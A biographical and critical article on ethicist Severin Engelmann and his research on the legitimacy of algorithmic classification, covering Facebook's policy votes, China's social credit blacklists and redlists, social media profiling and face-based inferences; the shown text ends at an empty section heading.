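# Severin Engelmann: career and research on the ethics of algorithmic classification

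## Education, posts and collaborators

Severin Engelmann is an ethicist who studies how digital systems sort people. For example, a government may publish a list of citizens who have not paid their debts, a social network may group its users by interest and political leaning so that advertisers can reach them, and software may label the person in a photograph trustworthy. Engelmann calls these classification systems, a term that covers both the technology and the organisation running it. He asks when such systems are legitimate, meaning that someone could justify them to the people they sort.

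He came to that question from the philosophy of technology and computer science. Some of his papers are conceptual. Others are based on records collected from government websites or on vignette studies, experiments in which participants judge a short scenario whose details vary from group to group.

### From Munich to New York

In October 2018 Engelmann won the Weizenbaum Student Prize for a master's thesis on Facebook's capacity to generate "data narratives", according to his Technical University of Munich (TUM) profile, *Severin Engelmann, Ph.D*. By then he was already publishing from the Professorship of Cyber Trust at TUM, where he earned his doctorate.

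The group, which also calls itself the Chair of Cyber Trust, works on security, privacy and online trust. The Technical University of Munich lists its themes as including the economics of security, the market for consumer information, people's behaviour around privacy and trust, and the ethics of artificial intelligence and algorithmic systems. Engelmann works mostly on the last of these. Jens Grossklags, who supervised him, has led the group since January 2017. Grossklags came from Pennsylvania State University and did his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where the information scholar Deirdre Mulligan was one of his advisers, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Jens Grossklags, Ph.D*.

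Engelmann spent two periods away from Munich as a doctoral student. From April to August 2021 he visited Anna Baumert's group on moral courage at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn. The following year he, Baumert and three colleagues published a research brief arguing for automated replies to online hate speech. From January to May 2022 he was a visiting scholar at Berkeley's School of Information, hosted by Mulligan.

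He submitted his thesis on 28 September 2022, and TUM accepted it on 15 June 2023. Grossklags examined it with Bettina Berendt, director of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and Malte Ziewitz of Cornell University. Ziewitz had advised Engelmann on his early research ideas at a summer school on privacy in Nijmegen in 2019.

On 1 September 2023 Engelmann became a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech, Cornell's campus in New York City, while remaining a guest researcher at TUM. His fellowship is with the Digital Life Initiative, which the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech* (2022) describes as a research group that studies the ethics, policy and politics of digital technology and its effect on quality of life. The initiative covers a wide range of topics. For example, its newsletter (Digital Life Initiative, 2020) advertised a fellowship in technology law and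 reported on a seminar about using mobility data to understand inequality during the pandemic. The title page of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists him as a postdoctoral fellow there as of July 2025.

### Collaborators

Engelmann rarely publishes alone. Grossklags co-authored all seven papers that make up the thesis. Mo Chen, who shared an office with Engelmann at TUM, worked with him on China's social credit system, the state programme that records, rewards and punishes the conduct of people and companies. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, groups three of Chen and Engelmann's publications under a single project in *Severin Engelmann*, a profile from his doctoral years. Chiara Ullstein worked with him on the studies of what people think software should infer from faces, and shares first authorship with him on two of them.

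Orestis Papakyriakopoulos has the most varied record of the group. He contributed methods for analysing large bodies of text to Engelmann's first paper on Facebook, worked on the face studies, and in 2023 published with Engelmann and Amy Winecoff on how voting buttons relate to political discussion on Reddit. Lisa Herzog, whose work spans philosophy and economics and who was then also at TUM, worked with Engelmann on whether a social network could be a democracy.

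Engelmann's main co-author at Cornell Tech has been Helen Nissenbaum, the founding director of the Digital Life Initiative, who studies subjects including privacy, bias in digital systems and accountability, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Helen Nissenbaum*. They argue that privacy law should not give up on categories of data, despite claims that AI can infer anything. Before joining her, Engelmann had drawn on her work in his thesis, which credits a 1996 paper by Nissenbaum and Batya Friedman as one of the first to define bias in computer systems.

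### Should users govern a social network?

Engelmann's earliest published research concerned who writes a platform's rules. His supervisor, Grossklags, had already lectured on user participation at Facebook (*Nutzerbeteiligung bei Facebook*, 2015) while at Pennsylvania State. In 2018 the two of them and Papakyriakopoulos published a study of the company's attempt to let users vote on its privacy policy.

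The study responds to problems with the usual ways of protecting users' privacy. Under "notice and consent", a platform publishes a policy and users agree to it, but few can follow a long legal text about data flows that even some privacy experts misjudge. Finer privacy controls can make matters worse, because people who feel in control disclose more. Under "privacy by design", engineers build systems that collect as little data as possible, but this conflicts with a platform's reliance on targeted advertising and with users' desire to share things. Given these problems, perhaps users should help make the policy.

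Facebook had tried letting users vote on its policies. In February 2009 it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left. Users protested, and the company backed down and announced that it would publish each draft policy and take comments for thirty days. If a draft drew more than 7,000 comments, users would have seven days to vote, and the result would bind the company if 30% of active users took part.

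Turnout never came close to the quorum. In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos count twelve proposals and three votes between 2009 and 2012, with turnout below 0.4% each time. In the first vote, 74.3% of voters approved the new system. In June 2012, 86.9% rejected a set of policy changes, but Facebook adopted them because too few people had voted. The final vote, in December 2012, was on whether to abolish the votes. About 88% of voters were against, but only 668,872 of about 1.06 billion active users had voted, more than 317 million short of the quorum.

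To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers collected 5,269 user comments from four dates around the final vote and looked for recurring topics using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method represents the comments as a table V, with a row for each comment and a column for each word. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries: H, which gives the weight of each topic in each comment, and W, which gives the weight of each word in each topic. The algorithm adjusts H and W until their product HW is as close to V as it can get. The researchers had to set the number of topics in advance, so they tried several numbers and chose eleven, which gave the least overlap between topics.

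Users made three complaints across the eleven topics. Some said nobody had told them about the vote, and some found Facebook's email in a spam folder the day after voting closed. Others pasted a demand to vote instead on proposals at our-policy.org, a site set up by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems. A third group posted ready-made legal declarations forbidding Facebook to use their data, often because they mistakenly believed the company owned their intellectual property.

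Engelmann and colleagues mostly blame the design of the process. Facebook cut the comment period to seven or fourteen days for some proposals. Users could only accept or reject a whole document, and their comments seemed to change nothing. Facebook also knew how to reach people, since its messages had measurably raised turnout in an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections. It used no similar messages for its own votes.

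The paper recommends a larger role for users in drafting, more time, and a turnout rule that users could meet. Its more interesting proposal is that outside organisations should supply competing accounts of what a policy means, and that users should vote after hearing several. People's decisions change with how options are presented, and only Facebook presented the options to its users.

The comments are good evidence of what annoyed the people who took part. They are much weaker evidence of why more than 99% of users stayed away, since those users left no comments and the researchers had removed all non-Latin characters, which excluded whole languages from the sample. The paper did not test whether competing accounts would produce better decisions or more voters.

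In a March 2019 blog post, *What would it take to turn Facebook into a democracy?*, Engelmann and Herzog moved from the failed experiment to the design of a better one. They borrowed an argument from debates about workplace democracy that those who hold power over others should answer to them, especially where important interests are at stake. They argued that Facebook's users have a claim to a say because they supply the data on which the company's profits depend and bear the risk that the data will be abused.

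Giving users a vote raises several difficulties. One person can open many accounts, so a fair vote needs proof of identity, but asking for official documents may shut out homeless people. Owners of fan pages can reach unlimited numbers of followers and could use that reach to swing a vote. If users elect representatives, someone has to draw constituencies by region, language or headcount (one option they mention is one representative per 100,000 users), and someone has to prevent rigging. Employees and investors also have interests, which suggests separate chambers, but it is unclear who would decide which chamber rules on what. Linguistic minorities need protection. Facebook's own data scientists best understand how profiling works, but their independence is open to doubt.

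Engelmann and Herzog think these problems are hard but solvable, and they offer a partial remedy for most of them. They set aside whether the advertising business would survive democratic control and how anyone could force the company to accept it. The second question looks decisive, given that Facebook had abolished its own votes against the wishes of nearly nine in ten voters. Engelmann, Herzog and Grossklags returned to the subject in 2020 with a full paper in the journal *First Monday* on the philosophical and technical sides of democratic social media.

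### Three levels of legitimacy

Engelmann's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Legitimacy of Digital Socio-Technical Classification Systems* (2023), leaves out the governance papers and focuses on classification. He argues that no single test can settle whether a large system is legitimate, because a system may comply with the law and pass both a security check and a bias audit, yet still have something wrong with it. He therefore examines legitimacy at three levels, with a case for each.

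At the level of the whole system, the questions are who runs it, what political and commercial pressures they face, and how they defend it to the public. The example is China's social credit system, which has public lists of the well-behaved and the badly behaved.

The next level is procedure, which covers how evidence is turned into a category, including how many clicks show that someone has an interest and who decided that clicks were the right sort of evidence. Engelmann takes social media profiling as his case because most earlier research had looked at its consequences, such as discriminatory advertising, and had neglected how platforms arrive at their categories. He draws on the sociologists of classification Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. Designers argue over what a category should mean while they are building a system. Once the system is running, that argument is no longer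 visible, and the category starts to look like a fact of nature.

Finally, even a well-run system with a careful procedure may make an individual classification that nobody should make on the evidence it uses. Engelmann's example is software that analyses faces.

This usefully separates different complaints, but the thesis examines a different system at each level and never follows one system through all three. China's lists also have procedures and individual entries that someone might contest. A reader cannot tell from this design whether a failure at one level tends to bring failures at the others.

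### Essentially contested concepts

Engelmann ends the thesis by claiming that understanding the legitimacy of these systems requires engaging with essentially contested concepts. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term in 1956 for concepts such as art or democracy, which inherently involve dispute about their proper meaning. Engelmann counts legitimacy among them.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, it had marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend.

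Both can be right. For example, if 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another, a tool might find 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of those it flags might reoffend. By Northpointe's standard, it treats the groups alike. But it flags 50 people in the first group, including 10 of the 50 who don't reoffend, which is an error rate of 20%. It flags 20 people in the second, including 4 of the 80 who don't reoffend, which is an error rate of 5%. Engelmann says that the two standards exclude each other in any decision process. That is slightly too strong, since they can agree if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. Those conditions seldom hold, so someone has to choose between the standards, and the choice can't be settled by calculation.

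Engelmann criticises two common approaches to AI ethics. Engineers who remove bias from a dataset have already chosen one meaning of fairness, often without defending it. Organisations that publish ethical principles leave the meaning so open that "fairness" can be whatever suits them. He argues that a running system imposes one interpretation of a contested concept on everybody, and that appealing to fairness or virtue cannot justify the system if the people subject to it have no way to dispute that interpretation.

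In his acknowledgements, Engelmann thanks Mulligan in particular for their discussions of essentially contested concepts during his stay at Berkeley, which ended four months before he submitted the thesis. He does not say which steps of the argument came out of those discussions.

The claim is easier to accept as a warning than as a test. If legitimacy is contested too, showing that a system has fixed one meaning of fairness is not enough to show that it is illegitimate, since every working system must fix some meaning. An account of how much room for dispute is enough would help, but Engelmann does not give one in the thesis. He also offers a firmer standard, that the evidence must support the inference. But when discussing faces, he says that only evidence should count in judging an inference, while in his closing remarks he says that classification systems need both evidential and practical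 justification. The two positions are compatible if sound evidence is a minimum and usefulness is considered only afterwards, but he never quite says this.

Engelmann also does not think that more evidence is always better. Philosophers who write on the ethics of belief often hold that a justified belief must consider all the available evidence. Applied to a social network, that rule would justify collecting everything about everyone. Engelmann asks whether a more moderate standard would be enough, and whether it should depend only on the stakes for the person classified or also on procedural rules. He leaves both questions open.

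## Blacklists and redlists in China's social credit system

Engelmann uses China's social credit system to argue that a classification system should be judged as a whole. The government's plan, published in 2014, covered fourteen economic sectors, such as finance and construction, and ten social ones, such as health care. The government wanted to reduce fraud, which by one Chinese estimate costs companies 600 billion yuan a year, and to help people without a financial history get loans. Engelmann took up the subject because media reports contradicted each other and very little was known about what the authorities had built.

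### How the lists work

A blacklist names people, companies and other organisations that an authority judges to have broken a rule. A redlist names those that have followed the rules or done something the authority admires. The central government sets broad goals and leaves much of the work to provinces and ministries, so there are hundreds of lists, which can include foreigners. For example, tax offices redlist reliable taxpayers, and the civil aviation authority blacklists passengers who smoked on board or used a fake passport.

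The best-known blacklist comes from the courts. People, businesses and organisations go on it when they fail to comply with a ruling, for example by not repaying a debt, and their names and identification details appear online, according to China Services Info's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade*. People commonly call such debtors *Laolai*.

Government agencies have signed agreements to jointly punish and reward listed people, so a listing by one agency brings consequences from others. A debtor on the courts' list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, and a blacklisted company may lose licences or public contracts. The thesis cites a planning agency's count of 26.8 million blocked flight bookings and nearly 6 million blocked train trips. People on redlists may get faster visa processing or free entry to museums.

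The lists also work through shame and praise. Anyone can look up an entry, and some courts actively publicize debtors. One court had the three state telephone companies expose debtors through text messages and the tone callers hear while waiting for an answer.

### What the Beijing records explain

In *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked whether readers of the lists could tell which behaviour leads to punishment and which to reward. They used Beijing's official credit website, which in 2018 held 1.2 million redlist entries and about 25 million records of bad behaviour in three registers.

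The researchers downloaded the first 1,000 pages of each of the three registers. This gave them 131,485 records of companies with unpaid debts, 30,625 of companies that had given the authorities false information, and 32,719 administrative penalties, mostly for traffic offences. They also read all 422 entries on people banned from the securities market.

Every blacklist entry explained why the person or company was there, usually with a reference to a law. No redlist entry did. Two of the entries that the paper reproduces make the contrast concrete:

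| | Company on the debtor blacklist | "Five-Star Volunteer" on the redlist |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Full company name and social credit code | Full name, gender and partly masked ID number |
| Conduct | A field describing the particular case | Number of hours volunteered |
| Rule | A reference to the regulation | None |
| Reason for listing | Given | Not given |
| Way to object | A form for up to 2,000 characters | The same form |

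The phrase "clear sanctions, vague rewards" describes the difference between the two entries. A company can learn from the first what to avoid, but a volunteer can learn from the second only that hours matter, not how many are enough or whether anything else counts.

The researchers do, however, think the volunteer's award probably required at least 1,500 hours, the lowest total on the list. The reason for another redlist title, "Class A Taxpayer", is also fairly clear. The study examined entries rather than the rules for each award, so it would have missed criteria that an agency published elsewhere.

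Engelmann and his co-authors consider several reasons for the difference. Rewards such as first-class train tickets are scarce, and clear instructions for earning them might produce too many claimants. The government may also want to keep honesty from becoming a transaction. Research on crowding out shows that paying people for a good deed can make them less likely to do it, because they begin to treat it as something they can sell or skip at a price. People would also give others less moral credit for honesty that was reliably paid. Or officials may simply have filled the blacklists with old legal records, which already contained reasons.

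The paper's data support the last explanation best. Beijing published 95.6% of the downloaded debtor records on a single day in June 2018, which suggests that officials moved an existing archive onto the site. Nothing in the records shows that anyone made the rewards vague on purpose.

That single-day batch also makes the sample a poor guide to Beijing's blacklists over time. Although the paper describes its 194,829 records as coming from blacklists and redlists, the three negative registers alone add up to exactly that number. The paper doesn't include the number of redlist entries the researchers read, which is an awkward omission in a comparison of the two.

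### Thirty provinces, hundreds of lists

In the next study, *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (2021), Engelmann, Chen and colleagues extended the work from one city to the whole country and looked for three properties. Diversity meant that the lists, their design and the information they gave differed between regions. Comprehensiveness meant the range of conduct the lists covered, and flexibility meant how fast an authority could add a new kind of list.

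Between June and December 2019, the researchers tried to collect data from 31 provincial-level websites, using servers in China because access from abroad was unstable. They could not reach Chongqing's site, which left 30. Each site had a different design, so they wrote a separate program to collect records from each.

Engelmann and his colleagues counted 273 blacklists and 154 redlists. Shanxi had 35 blacklists, while Inner Mongolia, Hebei and three other regions had one blacklist and one redlist each. The courts' list of debtors was the only one found in every region they studied. Twelve regions had a blacklist for tax offences, eight had one for companies that failed to pay migrant workers, and seven had one for polluters. Other blacklists covered fraud in marriage registration or charity.

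Most redlists rewarded ordinary compliance with the law, such as paying taxes, but some rewarded moral or political conduct. Tianjin had a "Tianjin Good Man" list, and Tibet had one for moral models and "Good Political Ideology". Chen and Grossklags, in *Social Control in the Digital Transformation of Society*, cite the 2021 study as evidence that no blacklist recorded purely moral failings.

A region with 35 lists does not necessarily exert 35 times as much control as a region with one, because a single list might cover several kinds of offence. The number of records the researchers could collect also varied, from 3 blacklist entries in Xinjiang to 30,281 in Guangxi, and they rightly did not estimate how many people each region punished.

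The new data also weaken the Beijing result. Of the 28 regions with records on the courts' debtor list, 24 gave some reason for the listing, compared with 16 of the 25 regions with redlist records. The gap was wider in Beijing, where all blacklist records gave a reason and no redlist records did. However, the standard was looser this time, since a field headed "honor content" counted as a reason. People on the debtor list had a more serious problem finding out how to leave it, since only six regions gave a removal date. Just eight of the 30 websites had a standard way to dispute a record.

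The pandemic then tested how flexible the lists were. Between 27 February and 30 March 2020, the researchers returned to the sites and reached 25 of them. Fifteen had coronavirus blacklists, and ten had coronavirus redlists for doctors, nurses, volunteers and donors. One entry from Henan was for a pharmacy that had raised the price of a pack of masks from 18 to 40 yuan and sold 20 packs. It paid a fine of 80,000 yuan and apologised to the public.

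Local governments could clearly publicise new offences within weeks. But ten of the fifteen blacklists were collections of news stories rather than tables of records. The pharmacy had broken an existing price regulation, so authorities already had the power to punish it, and only the publicity was new.

In the thesis, Engelmann adds that the lists serve as ratings of the regional governments that run them. A long blacklist may show Beijing that a province enforces the rules, but a list much longer than those of neighbouring provinces may suggest that dishonesty is common there. This account of officials' incentives is plausible, but none of the three studies tests it.

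### Stories about honest people and debtors

The national website, Credit China, also publishes short stories about real citizens. Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags examined these stories in a 2022 paper, *Ordinary people as moral heroes and foes*, to find out which norms the government was teaching and how.

The researchers randomly selected 100 of 156 stories of praise and 100 of 798 stories of blame. They coded each story for seven things: the moral conflict; what the main character thinks, feels and does; whether the writer attributes other virtues or vices to the character because of one; whether other people express approval or disapproval; and what label the character receives. In one story of blame, a man who owes 2,000 yuan thinks the sum is too small for a court to bother with. The researchers coded that belief under thoughts and his refusal to pay under actions.

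The stories of praise cover acts such as repaying debts despite being poor, returning lost wallets, looking after neighbours and refusing to sell shoddy goods. Every hero sacrifices some interest of their own. The writers describe the hero's thoughts in 95 of the 100 stories and credit the hero with further virtues, such as diligence or kindness, in 88.

All 100 stories of blame are about unpaid debts, ranging from about 300 dollars to 16 million. They are less than half as long on average, and only 27 describe the debtor's thoughts. Every story uses the word *Laolai*, and 59 give no justification for it. Typically, a court finds the debtor, sometimes by tracking social media accounts or sharing data with hotels and train companies, and the debtor then pays. In five stories the punishment also affects the debtor's family, for example by keeping a child out of an expensive private school.

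Engelmann and his co-authors connect the two kinds of character with the Confucian contrast between the *junzi*, or gentleman, and the *xiaoren*, or small man. Their sharpest criticism is that the stories generally don't say how the debt arose, even though people can fall into debt because they get ill or lose their jobs. The stories therefore present a type of bad person without showing whether that particular debtor could have paid.

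In 2025 the Supreme People's Court took up that distinction, using model cases to tell courts to separate debtors who can pay but refuse from those who cannot pay, according to GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement*. The researchers collected the study's stories in August 2018, so their results describe the first year of the series and may not match what Credit China publishes today.

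### Do the stories persuade anyone?

In the introduction to his thesis, Engelmann writes that the research illustrates how an authoritarian system "successfully legitimates" a national classification system through Confucian virtue ethics. The study doesn't support the word "successfully", because it examined how the government uses the stories to justify the system but didn't test whether citizens who read them accept the justification.

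The thesis cites an online survey by Genia Kostka of about 2,200 Chinese citizens, which found that around 80% viewed government and commercial social credit schemes positively. Approval was higher among older and more educated people. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's social effects, also reports broad approval, strongest among educated city residents, but says that younger people were the most supportive. It repeats a suggestion that these groups approve because they benefit most from good credit.

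There is evidence that many people liked the system, though Engelmann and his co-authors warn that surveys are hard to trust where the state monitors the internet. There is no evidence here that virtue ethics or the stories made people like it. They might approve because they want fraudsters caught or expect easier loans. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare people who had read the stories with similar people who hadn't.

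Even approval would not settle the matter for Engelmann, since he wants to know whether a system can be justified to the people it classifies. Later in the thesis he applies his point about contested concepts to China, where nobody can challenge the Communist Party's definition of honesty. That is a good argument against the system's legitimacy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of success. The two are consistent only if "legitimates" means that the state has found an effective way to promote the system, which he hasn't shown.

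### The myth of a single score

The researchers found no scoring mechanism in Beijing for their 2019 paper, and two years later they found no social credit score on any provincial website they could open. The sites sorted people into good and bad lists and did not rank serious offences above minor ones. Many foreign reports have described a system that watches every citizen and gives each one a score. The researchers partly shared this expectation in 2019, writing in their abstract that China's system should become the first nationwide digital scoring system.

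In *Rule of Trust*, Chen, Lin and Liu set out to correct myths in the international media. They describe a system that gathers and shares information, labels people and imposes joint sanctions on them. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, says that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan.

The myth grew out of commercial services that scored their customers and cities such as Rongcheng that tested points for residents. Engelmann and his co-authors describe participation in the city schemes as mandatory, but MERICS says that pilots rewarding conduct beyond what the law requires had ended or become voluntary. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, reports that one local scheme gave city residents and government staff better access to rewards, while rural residents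 faced more penalties.

The real system can still do harm, even though the imagined scoring system doesn't exist. Debtors, for example, can be barred from trains. The main complaints should be about disproportionate penalties, public shaming and unclear ways off the list, and much less about pervasive algorithmic surveillance. The 2021 study found little evidence of AI in the lists.

### The lists in 2025 and 2026

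The courts' blacklist has begun to shrink. In 2024 courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million through "credit repair", according to court figures republished by the brokerage Webull. A senior court official said the number of people on the list fell again in 2025, and told China Daily this was a "positive signal" about enforcement. It may be, but the list would also shrink if courts took more care to spare people who cannot pay and restored more people's credit, even if people were no more honest than before.

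New national rules that took effect on 1 April 2026 give companies clearer ways to have negative records removed. The rules, summarised in the law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025), divide these records into three levels. Serious ones stay public for one to three years, general ones for three months to a year, and minor ones for up to three months. Once the minimum period has passed, a company can apply for removal through Credit China if it has corrected its conduct and met its obligations. It should receive an answer within ten working days, or twenty in a complex case. If it never applies, the record is removed at the end of the maximum period. If it submits a false application, the record stays on the site for three more years.

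One of the defects that Engelmann and his colleagues found in 2019 was that few records had an expiry date. The repair procedure addresses this defect, but it does less to address the objection about contested concepts. A company that applies for repair accepts that it did wrong and promises to follow the rules, and it cannot use the procedure to argue that the rule it broke is a bad test of honesty.

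The authorities keep adding lists and names. From October 2026, the financial regulator will blacklist serious violators for three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). In August, customs officials blacklisted a small textile trader in Qingdao because they could not reach it and found it had left its registered address, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Customs Blacklists Ghost E-Commerce Firm* (2026) reports. The firm now faces stricter checks on its imports and exports.

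China is also planning broader ratings, mainly for businesses. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, which covers companies and not citizens at large. However, a 2025 guideline calls for credit evaluation of professionals in fields including finance, health care and education, according to China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*.

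The social credit system is still based on plans, departmental rules and agreements between agencies. The government published a draft of a national social credit law for comment in November 2022, but it had not been enacted as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's legislation-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*.

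## What software may infer from social media profiles and faces

Social media users see little of how a platform sorts them for advertisers, whereas companies can look up on China's credit websites how an authority has classified them. Engelmann uses the case of social media profiling to examine procedure, the middle level of his account of legitimacy. In a 2022 paper with Valentin Scheibe, Fiorella Battaglia and Jens Grossklags, he asks how platforms affect people's say over who they are by deciding what their clicks mean.

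### The formalistic self-concept

People tell a platform some things directly, such as their profession. The platform infers much more from what they reveal unintentionally, such as whom they follow and what they look at. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether three clicks on hiking boots amount to an interest in hiking. The software then applies that one interpretation, even though the behaviour could have several. Engelmann calls the resulting profile a formalistic self-concept, though he doesn't claim that it is the person. He objects that people cannot see, understand or dispute it.

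He draws on three philosophers to explain why this matters. Harry Frankfurt holds that people have desires about their desires, as when someone who likes meat wants to stop wanting it. Charles Taylor adds that people learn from others how to judge what is worth wanting. Marya Schechtman holds that people make sense of events by fitting them into a life story that others can also follow. The three disagree about how much other people contribute to a person's self-understanding, but Engelmann finds in all three theories the principles that people can justify and control the essential parts of how they understand themselves. Platforms give users little chance to justify or control their profiles.

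Making profiles more accurate would reduce users' privacy. People change, so profiling software has to be updated continually, often using a sliding window of recent data that drops whatever is older. With a short window, the software might infer from a week of browsing prams that the user has entered a new stage of life, when the user was only buying a present. Collecting more data would reduce such errors, but it would also expose more of the user's life. Platforms can use less data about each user by finding people who behave similarly and assuming that they all want the same things. Engelmann points out that this reverses Frankfurt's account, because other people's desires then determine which desires count as the user's own.

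The other trade-off is between transparency and autonomy. People who can read their profiles can contest them, but they may also start to believe them and change their behavior to fit them, especially if the same label keeps appearing.

### What users said about their profiles

The researchers asked 368 social media users about both trade-offs, recruiting them mainly in the United States through the research platform Prolific in the summer of 2021. All participants read the same description of a platform that stores its conclusions about each user in a "user data profile", and nothing varied between groups, so the study was a scenario-based survey, not an experiment.

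About 78% of respondents believed that a platform could draw correct conclusions about them, and 90% believed that it could identify their interests. Only 38% thought the profile would accurately describe their life since joining. While 72% wanted the platform to make sure the profile was accurate, just 18% wanted it to collect as much data as possible to do so. Engelmann concludes that users value privacy above accuracy. But "as much as possible" is an extreme option, and the answers don't show how much data people would give up for a modest improvement in accuracy.

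Almost everyone (97%) wanted access to the profile, and 90% wanted to be able to correct errors, though only 60% said they would be motivated to correct them. Most would compare the profile with how they saw themselves. Only 22% said that seeing it would make them re-evaluate who they were, and even fewer expected to rethink their politics or religion.

Engelmann writes in his thesis that he finds this immunity hard to believe. He is right to doubt it, because nobody in the study saw a profile and people could only predict how they would react to one. Some also expected smaller influences: 41% said they would look in the profile for a new interest, and 35% thought its predictions would affect what they bought. A better test would show some users their real profiles and check their views months later.

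Apart from these predictions, the paper notes that controls for users to inspect and correct their profiles would be difficult to design. But platforms already put great effort into giving advertisers detailed controls over the same attributes.

### Two portraits

Engelmann's work on faces shifts from how a system reaches its categories to whether it should make a particular inference at all. In 2019 he and Grossklags proposed that an inference from an image is reasonable if the belief is in proportion to the evidence in the image and more evidence of the same kind could change that belief. They applied this test to a public demonstration of software from the company Clarifai, which labeled two portraits.

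| Label | Portrait | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" | Woman | Reasonable and correct | Anyone can read it off the picture |
| "Smile" | Man | Reasonable but wrong | A face can show a smile, but this one doesn't |
| "Indoors" | Woman | Reasonable | Another picture of the scene could confirm or refute it |
| "Pretty" | Woman | Unreasonable | No further picture can refute a matter of taste |
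| "Intelligence" | Woman | Unreasonable | More portraits would not reveal a mental ability |
| "Crazy" | Man | Unreasonable | More portraits would not make it likelier |

The woman's portrait came from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist, so the software's judgment of her intelligence could be neither right nor wrong.

Engelmann and Grossklags call the last two labels category mistakes because they treat a physical feature as evidence of a mental one. This objection is too broad, since a physical feature such as a grimace can be good evidence of pain. The problem with "crazy" is that the shape of a face does not reliably indicate it, which is an empirical claim that needs evidence. The thesis cites extensive evidence that first impressions from faces are largely inaccurate, and a smaller group of studies that report some accuracy. Engelmann objects that many of the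 studies in this smaller group test numerous correlations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests twenty unrelated traits should expect one to look significant by chance.

### What 3,745 people would allow

Engelmann and Grossklags then ran an experiment with Chiara Ullstein and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, asking people outside AI what software should infer from faces. *The Reasonable Inferences Project*, a Technical University of Munich page, presents this experiment and two later ones as one line of research on what the public considers reasonable.

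The researchers recruited 3,745 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose it partly because its workers have labelled some of the most important image collections in computer vision. Each participant read one of two scenarios. In one, an advertising company analysed social media users' portraits to choose which products to advertise to them. In the other, an employer analysed application photos and used the results, along with other assessments, to decide who was suitable for a job.

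Participants were also assigned one of six words, judging whether an inference was reasonable, fair, justifiable, acceptable, responsible or appropriate, and half of them saw a dictionary definition of the word. Combined with the two scenarios, this made 24 groups of about 155 people. Neither the word nor the definition had a significant effect on the answers. If the answers had shifted with the wording, they would have been weak evidence of people's convictions.

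Everyone rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The researchers showed no portraits, since a particular face might have swayed the answers. The average ratings were:

| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Emotion expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
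| Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| Intelligence | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.29 | 5.18 |

Participants tended to reject inferences about all four character traits, whatever the purpose. They accepted the other inferences for advertising but were much less comfortable with them in hiring. The paper makes the stronger claim that a majority found inferences of gender, skin colour and emotion impermissible in hiring. This is hard to reconcile with the average ratings, since only skin colour passed the neutral score of 4, and only slightly.

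People rated inferring emotion from a face about as acceptable as inferring visible features such as glasses. Most who accepted emotion inference believed that a face shows what someone feels. Emotion researchers dispute this because expressions vary with the situation.

### Evidentialists and pragmatists

Participants also wrote 29,760 justifications for their ratings. Two researchers independently sorted 1,250 of them into categories such as "AI cannot tell" and "inference creates harm", and agreed almost perfectly. The team then trained RoBERTa, a language model, on about 1,000 labelled examples. It classified 95% of 250 test justifications correctly, and the team used it to sort the rest.

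Most justifications were of two kinds. Evidentialist justifications depend on whether a face provides enough evidence for the inference. For example, one participant rejected inferences about intelligence, saying that it comes from learning, education and experience, which don't show in someone's looks. Pragmatist justifications depend on whether making the inference would do good or harm. One participant wanted software to assess likability because employees work in teams and have to get along. The paper describes people as evidentialists or pragmatists, but the terms fit arguments better, since some participants said both that software could detect skin colour and that using it might be wrong.

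About three quarters of those who rejected the character inferences said that AI cannot infer character traits from a face. Of the minority who accepted them in hiring, 55% said the trait was relevant to the job, and only 22% said that a face reveals it.

Engelmann calls this kind of pragmatic reasoning a "legitimacy pitfall". An employer may have good reason to want trustworthy staff, but that doesn't mean software can detect trustworthiness in a photograph. If it can't, its answer is of no use to the employer. Engelmann worries that the same reasoning could excuse bad inferences by social robots or by systems that monitor drivers' moods.

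Engelmann holds that only evidence should count in judging an inference. This is a good argument against accepting an unsupported inference because it is relevant, but not against rejecting a well-supported one because it is irrelevant. Of those who rejected inferring skin colour for hiring, 48% called it irrelevant and 36% feared harm. Both objections would apply even if software identified skin colour perfectly, but Engelmann's view would exclude them.

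### AI students and laypeople

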